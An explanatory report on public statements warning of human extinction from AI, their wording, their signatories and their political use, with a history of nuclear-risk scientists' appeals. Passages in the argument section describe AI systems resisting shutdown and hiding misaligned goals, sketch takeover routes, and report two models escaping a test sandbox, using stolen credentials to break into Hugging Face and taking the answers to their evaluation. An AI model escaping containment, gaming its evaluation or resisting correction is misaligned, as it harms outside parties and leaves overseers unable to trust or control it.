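# Warnings of Human Extinction from AI by Technologists and Nuclear-Risk Scientists, and Who Should Speak on AI Risk

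## What the warnings say and who makes them

Since 2023, scientists, company heads and public figures have signed short public statements on the danger that artificial intelligence (AI) poses to human survival. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the best known on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence, its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

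The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. It also lists the heads of three of the companies that train the most capable AI models: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Philosophers, economists, pandemic researchers, climate scientists and nuclear scientists also signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the number of signatories at more than 350 on the day of publication. By October 2024, the list under the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* had about 690 names.

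The sentence contains no argument, and TRT World's *ChatGPT creator among experts warning of 'extinction risk' by AI* noted at the time that it gave no details about the threat. Readers have to look elsewhere to learn what the signatories fear, and they need a few terms first.

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. A catastrophe that left a few million survivors would not count. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" that this could happen very soon and irreversibly, and several pioneers of the field backed his warning, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Either loss of control or extinction can happen without the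 other. People might lose control of AI systems and survive, and a terrorist might cause extinction by using a perfectly obedient system to design a lethal pathogen.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental work, though definitions vary a little, even within one organisation. The page for the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Institute's press release for the same statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), requires this only on most cognitive tasks. The difference matters for a prohibition because a system that beat everyone at mathematics and programming but failed at many other tasks might meet the second definition but not the first.

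As of December 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading developers, produce new results in mathematics, and find and exploit security holes in real software. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement by employees of frontier developers. In it, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, commented that the companies were very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

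### The argument in four steps

The signatories do not all reason alike, but their most common argument for the risk of extinction is a scenario in which companies build AI systems that are far more capable than people and have different aims from ours. In this scenario, the systems escape correction and then gain the means to kill everyone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that machine ability is not capped at the human level, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Company staff worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the design and training of their successors, each generation builds the next faster than people could, and development moves too fast for anyone to check the result.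 Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that by June 2026, by Anthropic's own account, its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase. That figure makes this step hard to dismiss, but writing code is only part of research, so it does not show that AI systems have taken over the development of their successors.

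The second step is misalignment, in which a system's goals or behaviour diverge from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that stay hidden until the system has more freedom to act. Yudkowsky and Soares trace the problem to how developers make modern AI. Engineers grow a neural network through training instead of writing its aims line by line, and they cannot then inspect its plans as they could inspect a design. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a system able to rewrite itself will not keep the goals that its training specified. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* describes a system that treats people as an obstacle to completing its task, without hating them. Much therefore depends on how reliably training instils aims, and researchers have reached no consensus on whether complete alignment can ever be guaranteed.

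Developers could tolerate a misaligned system if they could always switch it off and retrain it, but a capable system has a reason to prevent shutdown because shutdown interferes with almost any goal. An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 offers some evidence for this. According to Nolan, two of the company's models broke out of a closed test environment, found an unknown vulnerability that gave them access to the internet, and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. There they took the answers to the cybersecurity test that OpenAI was using to evaluate them.

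The incident offers evidence both for and against the warnings. Containment failed, and the models reached their goal through another company's computers. But Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, and OpenAI later deactivated the one model of the two that was unreleased. Nolan does not describe either model trying to resist shutdown. People could still correct these systems, though they did so after the harm had occurred.

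Outsiders are most skeptical about how such a system would kill everyone. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* reports several ways that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, described to the news agency AFP. A system could use robots to make and spread new pathogens. It could persuade people to start a nuclear war, partly by hacking the early-warning systems that detect an attack. Or it could do something nobody has thought of. Russell said chimpanzees probably could not list the ways humans might wipe them out. This last argument is hard to refute, because if the adversary is cleverer than any human, our failure to name its method proves little. But it is also hard to use, because a claim that needs no method gives nobody anything to test.

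Researchers who have examined specific routes to extinction have found obstacles. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* reports that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons because command and control has strict safeguards. RAND added that this could change if AI became part of the decision chain or gained unauthorised access. In its scenario for an engineered pathogen, humans still carried out the attack. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's own Frontier Risk Council, goes further and calls the extinction arguments "sci-fi".

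Some of this disagreement is smaller than it looks, because it is about future systems and how soon they will exist. Business Today reports that one contributor to *MIT Technology Review* sees no realistic path to extinction from present-day capabilities. Russell also told AFP that existential fears do not concern current systems.

Every step has to hold for the argument to reach its end, so the probability of extinction by this route is a product:

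P(extinction) = P(capable) × P(misaligned, if capable) × P(uncorrectable, if both) × P(lethal, if all three)

Someone who gives each step an even chance arrives at about 6 percent, while someone who gives each step 90 percent arrives at about 66 percent. These numbers are only illustrations (a later section covers experts' estimates), but they show how two people can follow the same reasoning and reach probabilities that differ by a factor of ten. The steps are also not independent. A system able to defeat every attempt to switch it off probably has much of the skill it would need to acquire weapons, so anyone who grants the third step should raise their figure for the fourth.

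The argument also leaves out human malice. Russell thinks misuse by people, such as an AI-assisted terror attack, is the greater risk over the next year or two. Such an attack needs neither misalignment nor loss of control. The CAIS sentence covers both possibilities because it refers to "extinction from AI" without specifying how it would happen.

### The main statements

Public appeals about AI predate 2023, and the early ones asked for much less. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, dates the first to 11 January 2015, when over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers called for work on making AI systems robust and beneficial. The text, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), mentions "potential pitfalls" but not extinction. The signatories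 included Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory. Eight years later, CAIS noted that the leaders of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had not signed its sentence on extinction.

The requests became more specific in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and for a government moratorium if companies did not act quickly. The CAIS sentence, published two months later, proposed no policy. In February 2024 the Elders, a group of former heads of state and other senior figures, joined the Institute in a letter that addressed AI alongside the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

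The most far-reaching request is in the superintelligence statement, whose signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the statement to 22 October 2025. SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reports more than 700 signatories at the launch, including the political strategist Steve Bannon and the businessman Richard Branson.

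In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter, employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools that would let the world deliberately slow automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the first day and counted 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic was the largest employer, with 533. The letter warns that AI could outrun people's ability to understand or control it, but does not use the word "extinction". Soares complained that it played down the danger, as quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Employees who signed it endorsed a view about control and preparation, which does not establish whether they would also sign the CAIS sentence.

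| Date | Organiser | Request | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | More research on robust and beneficial AI | 11,251 |
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 31,810 |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Global priority for reducing extinction risk from AI | Over 350 at launch; about 690 by October 2024 |
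| February 2024 | The Elders and the Future of Life Institute | Action by world leaders on climate, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI | 2,672 |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Over 700 at launch; 134,015 in 2026 |
| July 2026 | Employees of frontier developers | US support for international work on tools to slow AI development | 1,224 a day after launch |

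Signature totals are a poor guide to a statement's weight because some lists are open to the general public, others are open only to a particular workforce, and the counts are inconsistent. The superintelligence statement's site has shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition, while the Institute's main site has shown 134,015. The next section covers how organisers draft these statements and check the names.

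### The speakers

The signatories include AI researchers, technologists and nuclear-risk scientists. AI researchers study or build AI systems. Technologists are founders, executives, engineers and investors in technology, whether or not they have done AI research. Among them, Bill Gates, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Josh Wolfe of the investment firm Lux Capital signed the CAIS statement. Nuclear-risk scientists are researchers and officials who have worked on nuclear war, weapons, safety or disarmament. One of them, Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, also signed the CAIS statement. Many signatories belong to none of these groups, including the musician Grimes, who is on the CAIS list, and Prince Harry, who signed the 2025 statement.

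CAIS sorts its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", but the two groups are poorly separated. Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Altman all run companies, yet Altman is listed under other figures and the first two as AI scientists. The other figures also include Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book-length case for the four steps, and the head of AI research at Google Cloud, while a director of marketing science at Meta is listed as an AI scientist. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and has studied the risk of nuclear war, is also listed under other figures.

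Signatories also change jobs, so a label that fitted someone's interests when they signed may not fit them three years later. Dawn Song signed the CAIS sentence as a professor at Berkeley and *Pacing the Frontier* as a vice-president for AI research at Meta. Anca Dragan went from Berkeley to Google between the same two signatures. Christiano signed the 2015 letter as a graduate student and the CAIS sentence as director of the Alignment Research Center, and gave the warning of September 2026 as an employee of Anthropic.

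For this reason, a reader can't judge a signature by job title alone and has to ask what the person knows, what they gain by signing, and whether their knowledge applies to AI. The answers often conflict. The chief scientist of a frontier developer knows unreleased systems at first hand but also has a stake in their success, and some sceptics told AFP that frightening warnings make AI look powerful and worth a large investment. A climate scientist who models the smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war probably has no such stake. That work is relevant to whether a catastrophe could kill everyone, but it has almost no bearing on whether a neural network will keep the aims its developers intended.

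## How a statement is worded, signed and used

Adding claims or demands to a public statement commits its signatories to more, but it also gives some people a reason not to sign. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a long letter with specific demands. Two months later the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a single sentence with no policy proposal. In October 2025 FLI published a statement that contained more than the CAIS sentence but less than its own 2023 letter.

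### Wording

The CAIS sentence is 22 words long. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose that he kept it short so that people who disagreed about the dangers or the remedies could all sign it. He did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which he thought would dilute the message. A supporter of licences for AI companies and an opponent of all new regulation can both sign it. So can people who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent or at 50 percent, because the text contains no probability, date or mechanism.

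In the lines above the sentence, the Center for AI Safety says the statement is also meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take the most severe risks seriously. In the technical sense, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. People can agree privately without having common knowledge that they agree. Suppose nine of the ten researchers in a laboratory fear a catastrophe, but each of the nine believes the others would find the fear ridiculous. All nine keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as confirmation. A public list of names can end this, because each researcher sees the others on it and knows they can see it too.

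In 2023, Hendrycks told Roose that even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers", and he called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. KSL's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning* quotes him making the same point about academics, many of whom "were sort of silently speaking among each other". A short text suits this purpose because the organiser only needs to make public who is worried.

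It is less clear what the signatories are worried about. Two days after the statement's publication, the security expert Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed it but did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken it to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, is a risk that deserves effort but not panic. He conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and not to the comparison. The mistake is easy to make because few people expect a pandemic or even a nuclear war to kill everyone, so the comparison suggests a milder meaning than "extinction" does.

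Signing the Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter of March 2023 meant endorsing much more. The institute wanted the six-month pause to be public, verifiable and joined by all key actors. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols that would ensure new systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called on governments to introduce new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. The reasons it gave included propaganda, lost jobs and nonhuman minds that might one day replace us.

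Anyone can see whether the companies have met a demand this specific, which is not possible with a "global priority". But its central term, "more powerful than GPT-4", still needed clarifying. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter's date, addresses the complaint that nobody knows what the term means. It describes the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold, but it does not specify one.

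The letter's demands also lost it support. Roose noted that few people at the leading laboratories had signed it, whereas the heads of three of them signed the CAIS sentence. Some people who feared extinction did not sign the letter either. The AI commentator Zvi recalls in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he refused to sign it because he found it deeply flawed, but was happy to sign the sentence. A missing signature is therefore poor evidence that someone is unconcerned.

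The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is 30 words long, about as short as the CAIS sentence, but it makes a demand. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support. The Future of Life Institute again says the aim is to create common knowledge, this time of opposition to a rush towards superintelligence. The statement's preamble lists fears from economic obsolescence to extinction without ranking them. Because the prohibition covers only one kind of future system, people who want more AI in medicine or industry can sign the statement, and several signatories said when signing that they want this.

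The two conditions drew most of the criticism. Zvi reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that any workable version of the prohibition "would not feel nice to sign", because stopping everyone would take a global authority with enormous power. Ball also could not see how existing research would continue under an "until proven safe" rule. He said he would have said nothing if the signatories had simply opposed superintelligence forever.

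The blogger Scott Alexander answered that people can first establish that they care about something and then work out a plan. Max Tegmark, the president of FLI, compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters called for a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Tegmark is right that in politics the call for a ban usually comes before the definitions, but Ball's reply is a good one. A factory inspector can see a child at a loom, whereas an inspector of AI companies would have to judge, before a training run ends, whether the system will exceed all humans at nearly everything.

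The wording also let people describe the same 30 words in opposite ways. Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter.

### Finding signatories and checking their names

Roose reports that Hendrycks's organisation, CAIS, first showed the sentence to a few prominent researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely, and that it then reached several of the large AI laboratories, where some employees signed. The order probably mattered, because an engineer who worries about looking foolish risks less by signing below Hinton than by signing first.

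The Center for AI Safety verified signatories through email confirmation or personal contact. This checks identity and consent, but Schneier's case shows that a person can pass the check after misreading the statement. The center's two labels for signatories add little information. "Other Notable Figures" includes both Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief. Readers can learn from the label that Robock is not an AI scientist, but not whether his field is relevant to extinction.

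Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the 2023 letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. By FLI's account, the other signatories did not help draft the letter and learned of it only when asked to sign. They could accept the whole text or refuse it. In the weeks before publication, FLI personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures. It listed the most prominent at the top, including Rachel Bronson, then president of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Members of the public could add their names on the website.

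Pranksters added false names to this open list almost at once, after someone shared the letter on social media before the press embargo ended. Pirate Wires' *Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared at the very top, along with the rapper Ja Rule elsewhere on the list. Altman's supposed signature would have meant he was asking his own company to stop work on its next model. Anthony Aguirre of FLI confirmed that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, which relies on the *Guardian*, also lists China's president Xi Jinping and Meta's Yann LeCun, who publicly opposed the letter, among the false signatories.

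FLI removed the names and tightened its checks, but it vouched only for the signatories at the top of the list, so the total is less reliable. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and FLI's 5 May copy of the letter had 27,565. A study written that spring put the figure above 50,000, but FLI still showed fewer than 32,000 three years later. Perhaps the higher figure includes submissions that FLI never accepted.

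For the 2025 statement, FLI recruited well beyond AI research and the technology industry. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025), an Associated Press report on the launch, names as signatories Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mary Robinson, the former Irish president. Prince Harry and Meghan also signed, as did the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Hardin also names two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI.

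O'Brien saw the inclusion of the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the list as an attempt to reach President Trump's supporters while Trump's staff wanted fewer limits on AI. Tegmark told him that earlier disputes had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" and that the criticism had now become mainstream. Tegmark had also written to the heads of all the major American AI developers, but did not expect them to sign. He thought competition kept them from stopping on their own, and he wanted to stigmatise the race until the US government stepped in.

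The signatories ask for both a scientific consensus that superintelligence is controllable and public support. An admiral or an actor cannot help to establish the consensus, but a coalition that runs from Bannon to Rice is at least some evidence of public support, since people who agree on so little else are unlikely to have signed out of party loyalty. Mullen and Rice also know how governments handle threats to national security, which the preamble names among its concerns.

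FLI released a poll of American adults on the same day. Transformer, whose publisher receives money from FLI, gives the breakdown in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Thirty percent thought that superhuman AI should never exist, and another 34 percent would allow it only once developers can show that it is safe and controllable. Together they make up the 64 percent that FLI cites in support of its statement. Five percent favoured the present unregulated development, from which Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That conclusion goes too far, because a person can reject unregulated development and still want American companies to build superintelligence first under some rules, and 64 percent chose answers close to the statement's position.

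### Why people sign

The best evidence about signatories' reasons comes from two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023). For *Why They're Worried*, they emailed the first hundred signatories of the FLI letter with public email addresses, and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through one of two questionnaires. The respondents came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

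Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed, and some did not think a six-month delay was even the right step. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. A large majority did not agree with the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong. Moshe Vardi of Rice University, whose name FLI displayed among the prominent signatories, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

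They signed anyway because they agreed that companies were developing AI too fast and expected the letter to attract attention. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious", since a firm that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. The roboticist Alan Winfield had regulators in mind, and said that they would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave reliably in unfamiliar situations, would have been content with public attention even if the moratorium failed.

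Their worries were just as varied. Struckman and Kupiec heard about misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, voice-cloning fraud, unemployment, the treatment of low-paid data workers and the power of a few companies. Many blamed these problems on developers releasing systems whose inner workings they do not understand. Winfield called this "just bad engineering". Vardi said doomsday was not upon us and people had to deal with present dangers. By contrast, James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1 percent chance of eradicating humankind.

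People who disagreed about the danger sometimes considered the same remedy. Vardi and the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola both raised the idea of controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, though with different degrees of conviction. Vardi would consider this policy, one of the strictest in the study, without sharing the fear of extinction that would seem to justify it.

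Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample is biased. They heard only from signatories, so the study leaves out researchers who rejected the letter's caution and those who shared it but disliked the proposal. About three quarters of the people they wrote to did not reply, and signatories with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves than those who simply agreed. Early and MIT-connected signatories are also overrepresented. The sample of 37 therefore cannot be used to estimate what share of some 30,000 signatories believed in a pause or feared extinction.

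But a small and biased sample can still show that some people sign without agreeing with every line, and a few such people are enough to make it unsafe to infer full agreement from a signature. As an invented example, suppose an organiser invites 100 people, half of whom believe a particular claim in the text. If 40 of the believers and 20 of the others sign, a third of the signatories do not believe the claim. A signature is still evidence of belief, since believers are twice as likely to sign, but it is weak evidence about any single person. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, told the students that he weighed up the letter and signed because "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

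Signatories of the later statements made similar compromises. Zvi reports that Nate Soares would have written the superintelligence statement differently but signed it because he didn't want to make too much of small differences. In Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, an investor explains that he had refused earlier appeals for a pause because he hoped the laboratories would make more progress on alignment. He and his wife signed this statement because they thought AI's capabilities had outrun everyone's preparations. He called signing "a small act without any immediate consequences" but felt that staying silent had become wrong. A reader of the list could not have known that he had changed his mind.

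### What the press and officials did with the statements

The CAIS sentence is a recommendation about priorities, but newspapers reported it as a prediction. Schneier was surprised by headlines such as the BBC's, in which experts warned that AI "could lead to extinction". CAIS partly encouraged this reading by heading its own press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", although the signatories had agreed only that the risk of extinction from AI deserves priority "alongside" nuclear war. The release also described the coalition as "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems, but signatures can show only that many informed people hold a view, not that it is correct.

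Governments responded quickly, mostly with public comments. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement online and wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully. When a reporter asked about it, President Biden's press secretary said that the country had to mitigate AI's risks to seize its opportunities.

The most prominent official use came on 13 September 2023, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the entire sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She attributed it to hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts, and said the window for guiding the technology was narrowing. She urged Parliament and the member states to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible, and called for an international body on AI's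 risks and benefits, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. She also announced that the EU would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups to train their models.

The sentence neither implies any of this nor conflicts with it. The Commission had proposed the AI Act two years before the CAIS statement, so the warning lent urgency to a law already in draft. The offer to start-ups would help companies build more AI, which some signatories are unlikely to have wanted. Because the statement left out remedies, Hendrycks could unite people who disagreed about policy, but he could not control which policies politicians attached to their names.

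The FLI letter had a more definite purpose, and FLI soon pointed to results in its FAQ. It noted that within the same week the Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT, and UNESCO had called on governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI. The Center's request is weak evidence of the letter's influence, because the Center's president, Marc Rotenberg, was a prominent signatory. UNESCO already had its framework and, by FLI's account, used the letter to press member states to move faster.

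No pause followed the letter. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote on its first anniversary that the companies had, if anything, sped up, investing vast sums in infrastructure for larger models. O'Brien reported in 2025 that no major AI company had heeded the call, and that Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, had been quietly founding his own AI company at the time. Aguirre was encouraged by what governments had done. Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act.

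It is very hard to say how much of this the letter caused. ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, and the European law was well advanced. Reiner similarly told Struckman and Kupiec that nobody can know whether the companies would have rushed even faster without the letter, though he believed that they had slowed down. Aguirre's account a year later does not support that belief, but it cannot rule it out.

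The superintelligence statement met open resistance. Transformer reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI, and that David Sacks, who led White House AI policy, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" the week before the statement's launch. No government has since prohibited superintelligence.

Opponents can use a statement too. Zvi was at first glad that the 2023 letter existed, though he would not sign it, and he now considers that a mistake. In his view, critics have for years used the letter to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, assuming that such a person must have wanted a pause in 2023 or must want one now. He thinks it also weakened the CAIS sentence, whose signatories had not asked for a pause.

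## How nuclear-risk scientists and organisations came to sign

Scientists signed public warnings of human extinction long before anyone signed one about AI. On 9 July 1955, in London, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a warning about the hydrogen bomb that he, Albert Einstein and nine others had signed. Seventy-one years later, Nobel laureates ended a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons with a quotation from that warning.

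### The manifesto, the Bulletin and Pugwash

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, and fallout covered a Japanese fishing boat and its crew of 23. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London, studied the fallout and worked out that the bomb had three stages, the last of which released far more radioactivity than the US authorities admitted. Rotblat (2001) recalls in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that he told Bertrand Russell, who became increasingly alarmed. Russell warned the public in a BBC broadcast that December and then began to collect signatures from eminent scientists.

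Russell wrote to Einstein first because he expected others to follow Einstein's example, according to McMaster University's *Einstein's Approval of the Manifesto*. Einstein agreed a week before he died. CAIS did much the same in 2023, approaching Geoffrey Hinton and a few other prominent researchers first. Russell also wanted signatories from the left and the right, but only one came from a communist country, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld.

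The *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) gave reasons for its warning, which the CAIS sentence does not. It said that radioactive dust could spread much further than people had supposed, and that the best authorities agreed a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race", though none called this outcome certain. Russell and Einstein also wrote that, in their experience, an expert's view of the danger depended on knowledge and not on politics, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". They offered no survey to support this, and the same claim would be hard to make about AI, because Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, disagree about the danger.

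At least three of the eleven signatories had done wartime nuclear research, though few had worked on the bomb. Rotblat wrote that he was the only one with experience of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic weapons. He was probably mistaken, since EBSCO's *Percy Williams Bridgman* reports that Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, studied the compressibility of uranium and plutonium for the project. Nippon.com's profile *Yukawa Hideki* reports that the third, Hideki Yukawa, joined a Japanese navy project on nuclear energy from uranium, which ended before Japan's defeat and contributed nothing to the war effort.

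Nine of the signatories held Nobel Prizes, but Russell's was for literature. Hermann Muller had won his for showing that X-rays cause mutations, which is relevant to fallout but not to building bombs. Russell asked Rotblat to chair the press conference in case reporters raised technical questions about the hydrogen bomb, though Russell handled the questions very well himself.

Yukawa hesitated more. When reporters asked him about the Bikini test in March 1954, he refused to answer because the subject was outside his research. The next evening he told an audience that he was an amateur in nuclear matters and that the country had many better experts. Within days he changed his mind and wrote a newspaper essay arguing that protection from atomic power must come before every other goal. He had decided that a physicist could speak about the aims of policy without being an expert on the weapon.

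The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was almost ten years old when Russell read out the manifesto. In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, urged the US government not to use the bomb against civilians and to seek international control of nuclear energy. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) names Eugene Rabinowitch as the main writer of the committee's Franck Report, which seven people signed. The government did not follow its advice. Rabinowitch became the Bulletin's first editor that December, and in 1947 the magazine introduced the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe.

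The manifesto led to a second organisation, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. Russell and Einstein had asked scientists to meet, and 22 from ten countries, including the Soviet Union, did so in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who was born there, paid for the meeting. The participants then set up the conferences, which still bring scientists together in private to discuss weapons and disarmament.

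People attend Pugwash meetings as individuals and represent only themselves. Pugwash's leaders were also cautious about putting the organisation's name to texts or causes, even ones they agreed with. In 1960 the Soviet government invited Pugwash to send delegates to a world congress on disarmament in Moscow. Some committee members wanted to accept because Pugwash had the same aim. Rotblat objected that the congress was a propaganda exercise and would discredit Pugwash in the West, and the committee declined.

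### Bronson's signature and the Bulletin's position

Rachel Bronson, a political scientist who had led the Bulletin since February 2015, signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023. EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* reproduces the list of signatories, which gives her title as president. In May, *Newsweek* ran an article she had co-written, headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century". Her name is not among the prominent ones that the Center for AI Safety displays under its one-sentence statement on extinction, and her support for the pause is not evidence that she signed that statement.

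The Bulletin's own coverage of the CAIS sentence was sceptical of the people giving the warning. The day the sentence was released, Goudarzi (2023), a Bulletin journalist, asked why companies would release and keep improving a technology they feared so much. She wrote that AI is not a tsunami, and that if it causes existential worry, perhaps developers should slow down. She also suggested that the loudest voices might not be the clearest about what the technology could do, and quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who accused the "AI bros" of using a monster to distract people from data theft and other present harms. Goudarzi's view that language models were not very good at innovating is out of date now that AI systems produce new results in mathematics.

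A week later, Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) asked the Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, about the contrast. Mecklin said Goudarzi had simply reported the statement and noted the different views of AI's dangers. He saw no inconsistency, because the Bulletin's staff and contributors had always held varied views, citing the *Newsweek* article as an example. He thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the possible harms seriously. He also said that experts disagreed about whether machine superintelligence would ever exist, and that members of the Bulletin's Science and Security Board had discussed the question.

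That board sets the Doomsday Clock, so its annual statement is a better guide to the organisation's position than the president's signature. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024), the board acknowledged that the progress of systems such as GPT-4 had led some respected experts to fear existential risks. It called the point "highly contested" and noted the opposing view that such fears distract from immediate harms. It argued that AI can only threaten people physically through a link to devices that change the physical world. If someone connected ChatGPT to a nuclear launch button, it said, the threat to humanity would come from the weapons and not from the AI. The board saw the existential danger in "bad human decisions" to put AI in control of important physical systems.

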